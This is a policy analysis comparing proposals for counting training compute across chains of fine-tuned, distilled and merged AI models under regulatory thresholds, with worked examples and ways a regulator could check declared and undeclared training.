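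## Proposals for counting compute across a chain

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so how a rule treated later steps mattered little. Distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training can now use a great deal of compute, and existing rules often don't count it. Several researchers and an industry body have proposed more exact ways to count compute. They disagree mainly about how far back along a chain the count should go and which steps are small enough to ignore.

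### A 15% rule for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their proposal while the American executive order was still in force. The order had no rule on fine-tuning, so they suggested one. Fine-tuning would count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations only once it exceeded 15% of the compute used to train the original model, either in one step or in several added together.

Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want to count every step, because fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Most of the modified versions had used a tiny fraction of the original model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest addition of compute that would reliably make a model more capable in general, and treated anything larger as effectively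 retraining.

They took their figures from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of scaling laws by DeepMind. In their reading of it, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and varies by about 1% for random reasons. A fall of 2% is then the smallest that one can be 95% sure is real. The compute needed for it is

new compute / original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more than the original, which they rounded up to 15%.

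This calculation is right only if the 2% refers to the part of the loss above 1.69, the floor in the Chinchilla formula that no amount of compute can remove, because the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to that part. The formula gives the Chinchilla model itself a total loss of about 1.94. Lowering that total by 2% would take roughly three times the compute, not 1.144 times. Lowering only the part above the floor by 2% would take 1.144 times the compute, but it would reduce total loss by only about a quarter of one per cent.

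The figure also comes from pretraining, and later training can be far more efficient. NVIDIA added little more than 1% to Llama's compute and gained 33 points on GPQA Diamond. Pistillo and Villalobos mention UL2R, a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A 15% rule would exclude all of these steps.

Their worked example doesn't fit the rule either. They say that with a 15% limit, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold. But adding 15% to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. A 15% addition brings the total to 10^26 only if the original model used at least

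10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The figure of 1.5 × 10^25 may come from confusing the size of the original model with the size of the addition, since it is 15% of 10^26. The error would matter because the estimate of how many developers a regulator would have to watch uses the same figure.

Near the threshold, the 15% rule is more lenient than California's law. The near-threshold model from the comparison of American laws starts at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and receives two additions of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each. Together the additions are 13% of the original compute, so they would not count under the rule. The recorded total would stay at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, although the true total is 1.02 × 10^26.

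The best part of the proposal is the phrase "in the aggregate", which the European one-third rule lacks. If the baseline stays at the first model, two successive additions of 14% would both count. But Pistillo and Villalobos don't specify whether the aggregate includes other companies' work. If each new company could measure only its own addition against the model it received, 17 steps of just under 15% could multiply the total by about ten without any of them counting.

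### Lower thresholds for reused and enlarged models

For other techniques, Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the threshold instead of the count. They group distillation with two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent teaches a new one, which may surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier agents to train a new one faster than they could from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can save up to about 90% of the compute. They propose that a regulator either cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold or divide the threshold by ten when models are reused, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the European Union.

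The first remedy resembles the distillation clause that New York later dropped. It would work only if the regulator could find out about the teacher model.

The evidence for dividing by ten is mixed. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation cut the compute needed to match an earlier agent 10- to 15-fold, but cut the compute needed to surpass it only two- to fivefold. For language models, the distillation results plotted in the proposal show a saving of at most 60%, which would justify dividing by at most 2.5. The proposal also relies on examples of students much smaller than their teachers, but a smaller student isn't necessarily as good as its teacher.

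A tenfold cut could also hold a student model to a lower threshold than its more capable teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including its base model, so it would exceed the reduced European threshold of 10^24. Its teacher, R1, used about the same amount and scored higher on every test, but would face the ordinary threshold of 10^25 unless the regulator decided that R1's training on answers from its own earlier version was also reuse.

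Model expansion, the last of these techniques, adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. In published experiments, it saved 20% to 76% of training compute. The 76% figure comes from an image model, and the savings Pistillo and Villalobos list for small language models range from about 20% to 60%. They propose halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth as a precaution.

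Such discounts are meant to make the count follow capability more closely, but a regulator would have to know which techniques a developer had used and keep the discounts up to date. The proposal also has no rule for a chain that combines several techniques. Multiplying the discounts would probably overcorrect, for the same reason that compute-equivalent gains rarely multiply.

### Counting teachers but exempting open models

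Casper and colleagues offer seven principles for counting cost and compute. They want rules that are hard to game, that don't discourage companies from working on safety, and that give consistent results across companies and countries.

Their count starts from a broad definition of development, which includes curating data, training models, building scaffolds and testing, but not human labour or buying hardware. A developer that trained a teacher model to distil it into a student would have to count the compute for both models. It would also have to count branches that it trained and later discarded. Counting these branches makes sense when they helped the developer choose, as when a company trains four versions to find the best one.

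They then exempt openly available resources, including open-weight models, except for models that the developer itself released within the previous six months. Without this exception, a company could publish its base model one day and leave that model's compute out of its count the next.

For most of the chains described so far, the exemption removes the inherited compute from the count. The table compares the total for the whole chain, including outside teachers where they are known, with what would remain after the exemption.

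| Model | Whole chain (FLOP) | After the exemption (FLOP) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 15% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B student | 7.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 50% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 4.2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | 99% |
| Eighth model in the European example, if every company publishes its model | 2.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 75% |

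The Composer models stay above 10^25 because Cursor did most of the training itself. DeepSeek could leave out the compute that Alibaba used to train Qwen, but not the compute it used to train R1, which it released at the same time as the student. Llama-Nemotron Ultra drops to a twentieth of the European threshold because both its base model and its outside teacher were open. The exemption therefore has the largest effect on chains of small steps, where nearly all the compute is inherited.

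Excluding the compute that other companies used earlier in the chain still has practical advantages. Developers don't have to trace that compute, and anyone who only lightly fine-tunes a very large open model doesn't have the model's compute counted as their own. Because every competitor can download the same open model, its compute is also a poor indicator of the resources of a company that uses it.

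These are good reasons not to treat the last developer as if it had trained the base model. But they concern who should bear the burden, and the final model is just as capable whether or not its base was open. A law could use the whole chain's compute to decide whether somebody must test the model, and the last developer's own compute to decide how much else that developer must do. The European Commission already does something like the second part by limiting a modifier's paperwork to the modification it made.

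The six-month limit also leaves a gap for developers who wait longer than that between models. Suppose a company publishes a model every seven months, each built on the last with another 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The fifth model would have taken a total of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but such a rule would count only 9 × 10^24.

### What the industry would leave out

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* describes how the leading AI companies, which the Forum represents, think developers should measure training compute. It leaves more out of the count than Casper and colleagues do.

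Compute used on discarded branches doesn't count, because the final model doesn't explicitly contain what they learned. Recomputation doesn't count either. It saves memory during training by calculating some intermediate results again instead of storing them, but it doesn't improve the model. If a product combines separately trained models, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, each counts as its own model. But if a developer joins several models and then trains them together, all their compute counts towards the result. Neither rule covers a plain average of several models with no further training.

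The brief has no rule for a company that starts from another developer's model. It was probably written with a single developer in mind, and most of its exclusions are reasonable for that case. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches from the count, arguing that experiments advance the field rather than one particular model.

The Forum would also accept any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%. Its examples are minor operations inside the model, such as normalisation, so it probably didn't mean to let a developer omit a whole training step. Erben and colleagues would let a provider leave operations out of its detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. They chose 20% because their two methods of estimating compute still differ by about that much after averaging.

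Leaving out small amounts of compute is sensible for a single model, since amounts smaller than the measurement error are hardly worth tracking. In a chain, though, the omissions can add up. If each step makes up a fifth of the new total, it multiplies the compute by 1.25, and eleven such steps multiply it by more than eleven. To keep the omissions from accumulating, each developer would have to carry forward the compute that earlier developers left out.

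Finally, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, a developer should report only the best variant in each six-month period. Full assessments are expensive, and testing every variant would reveal little. If the same approach applied to companies that build on others' models, Cursor would have reported Composer 2.5 but perhaps not Composer 2, which came out two months earlier. This would leave a gap in the record, which matters because another company could build its own model on an unreported variant.

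### The whole causal history

A proposal on an online forum goes much further. It would require inspectors to oversee training runs above one compute threshold and forbid runs above a higher one by default. It would count all the computation in a run's causal history since September 2021 towards both thresholds. That includes computation for the base model, any models that may have generated some of the training data, the models behind those, and so on.

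One proposal is to measure the size of a model's "compute graph", a map of every computation that led to the model. In principle this is the most complete rule, because the total still includes earlier compute after distillation, merging or fine-tuning, whichever company did the work. If four merged models share a base model, its compute is counted only once.

Hardly anyone could calculate the total compute across a chain. Suppose a university group trains a small model on recent web pages, using 10^22 FLOP. If some of those pages contain answers written by Llama 3.1 405B, the model's total must include Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3,800 times the group's own compute. The pages probably also contain text from closed models, as DeepSeek's training data did, and only the owners of those models know how much compute they took.

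Even with perfect records, the total would be of little use. Once text from the largest models has spread across the web, nearly every new model inherits their compute, so a classroom project and a frontier model may both be far above the threshold.

Under the proposal, a developer can avoid further tracing if its model starts from random weights and learns only from data that provably existed before September 2021. A regulator would need only proof of the data's age to check this. However, the model would know nothing about later events, and the developer could not use distillation or synthetic data.

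A narrower version would be easier to apply. It could count only models whose parameters a developer reused or whose outputs the developer deliberately generated or bought, and ignore AI text that happened to be on the web. That would still cover DeepSeek's student models and Llama-Nemotron Ultra. But regulators would have to prove that a company had collected a competitor's outputs on purpose.

### A cap on each run

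*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban large training runs outright, whereas the proposals so far set when a developer has extra duties. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Other runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

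*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate numerical limit for post-training. Three others set a total limit of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues added the lower cap because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the parameters of many. Governments can't recall those models, but they can stop people from making large changes to them. The draft therefore treats all further training of an older model as post-training, even continued pretraining.

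The table applies these limits to steps from earlier chains, as if the treaty had been in force when the developers took them.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek fine-tunes Qwen 32B on R1's answers | 2 × 10^21 | allowed without approval |
| NVIDIA fine-tunes its compressed Llama | at least 3 × 10^22 | needs approval |
| NVIDIA continues the pretraining of that model | 1.3 × 10^23 | forbidden |
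| Moonshot runs its second pretraining for Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 × 10^24 | forbidden |

The first row is a warning about per-run limits in general. DeepSeek's step used a fifth of the amount that triggers monitoring, yet it produced a model that solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. (The treaty also restricts AI research, and that part might cover distillation.)

The caps apply less clearly when a developer repeats a permitted step. Article II defines them in terms of a "training run", and Article IV forbids any run that exceeds them. Neither article requires adding up the compute of successive runs. A developer could pretrain a model with just under 10^24 FLOP and then carry out five post-training runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^24. But the commentary describes the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", which suggests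 that Scher and colleagues meant the cap to apply to the combined total.

In practice, other parts of the treaty would limit such a chain. For every run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They would see each step and could refuse the next one. Below 10^22 FLOP, hardware would limit the chain, because any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, and dividing the work into a hundred runs would not shorten that time.

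The treaty controls the accumulation of compute mostly by limiting how quickly anyone can compute without supervision. That limit applies regardless of where one run ends and another begins, but it requires governments to find and monitor nearly all the world's AI chips. For monitored runs, a clause that added up all training since a fixed date would remove the ambiguity about what counts as one run.

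### Records that could support a count

Every rule that counts compute from earlier steps in a chain depends on information that the last developer may not have. A lineage record could provide it. For each training step, the developer would list the starting model or models, the compute added, and any outside models used as teachers. The developer could identify each starting model by a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the model's parameters and changes if anyone alters them. The next developer would receive the record with the model and add its own entry.

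Once a regulator knows a merged model's parents, it could count their shared ancestor a single time, as Erben and colleagues recommend. For mixture-of-experts models that a developer assembles from existing models, they would count only the largest component. A model assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They admit that this could hide compute, and would change the rule if developers began to exploit it.

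Companies should also itemise the entries. A single total is hard to convert from one rule to another, because nobody outside the company knows what it includes. With separate figures for inherited compute, new training, generated data, teachers and discarded branches, a regulator could apply any of the rules above to the same report and recalculate old totals when the law changed. Cursor did not give the FLOP for each stage of Composer 2.5's training, so outsiders had to work out the total from a percentage.

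Erben and colleagues say providers should keep records of the chips used in each phase, how efficiently they ran, the length of training, the model's architecture, and the method and assumptions behind the compute estimate. These records would be enough to check most individual steps. To cover a chain, providers would also need to record at least the base model, which isn't on the list.

They do address when to report if several companies train a model in turn. In their view, a company should notify the regulator once it is reasonably certain that the compute from the original training plus its own will exceed the threshold. This is close to the sum test that the Commission dropped from its guidelines.

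### Checking declared and undeclared training

A regulator has to check the records. For training that a company has declared, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an estimate based on the chips with one based on the model's size and data. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two even if the company is honest, but a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that something was wrong. The regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used.

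These checks are too coarse to detect a small step from the total alone. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the two methods usually differ by about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while a step that adds 15% uses only 1.5 × 10^24. The regulator would have to check each step against that step's logs, which is another reason for itemised records.

Cloud companies could help count compute across a chain, since they already measure their customers' use for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much compute each customer consumes. Even if a cloud company doesn't know what a customer is doing, the customer's total use over a period is an upper limit on the compute for any one task, and for all the training steps it ran there in that period. If a customer used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on one company's cloud in a year, it can't have added more than that to a model there that year,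 however it divided the work.

This limit covers only one customer at one provider. It doesn't include inherited compute, and Erben and colleagues warn that a determined company could spread its training over several providers. Splitting a run this way resembles structuring in finance, where someone breaks up a large transaction to avoid a reporting limit. Banks can often detect structuring because they must know who their customers are, and Erben and colleagues suggest a similar duty for cloud companies.

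Undeclared training is harder to find, especially in small steps. One option is to map large computing clusters. The revoked American order required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 leading chips of the time. But a cluster of a thousand such chips, a hundredth of the reporting threshold, could perform 1.5 × 10^24 operations in about six weeks at 40% of peak speed. That would be enough to add 15% to the training compute of a 10^25 FLOP model.

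Regulators could also check a model's reported compute against its performance. Scaling laws roughly predict how well a model should perform for its compute, so regulators could investigate models that do far better. This could work well for chains with missing ancestors. If a developer reported DeepSeek's Qwen student as a model of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, its mathematics scores would be far higher than that figure predicts. Better data and training methods also raise scores, so the check would produce some false alarms, and it wouldn't identify which ancestor is missing.

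A regulator who suspects that a model was fine-tuned from a particular base model could compare the two models' parameters, since fine-tuned models usually stay close to the original. The comparison wouldn't identify a teacher, so there regulators would depend more on company records and on employees who report false records. Erben and colleagues want the law to protect those employees.

Much of this evidence would also be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Union would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation from cloud companies to check even the training that developers declare.
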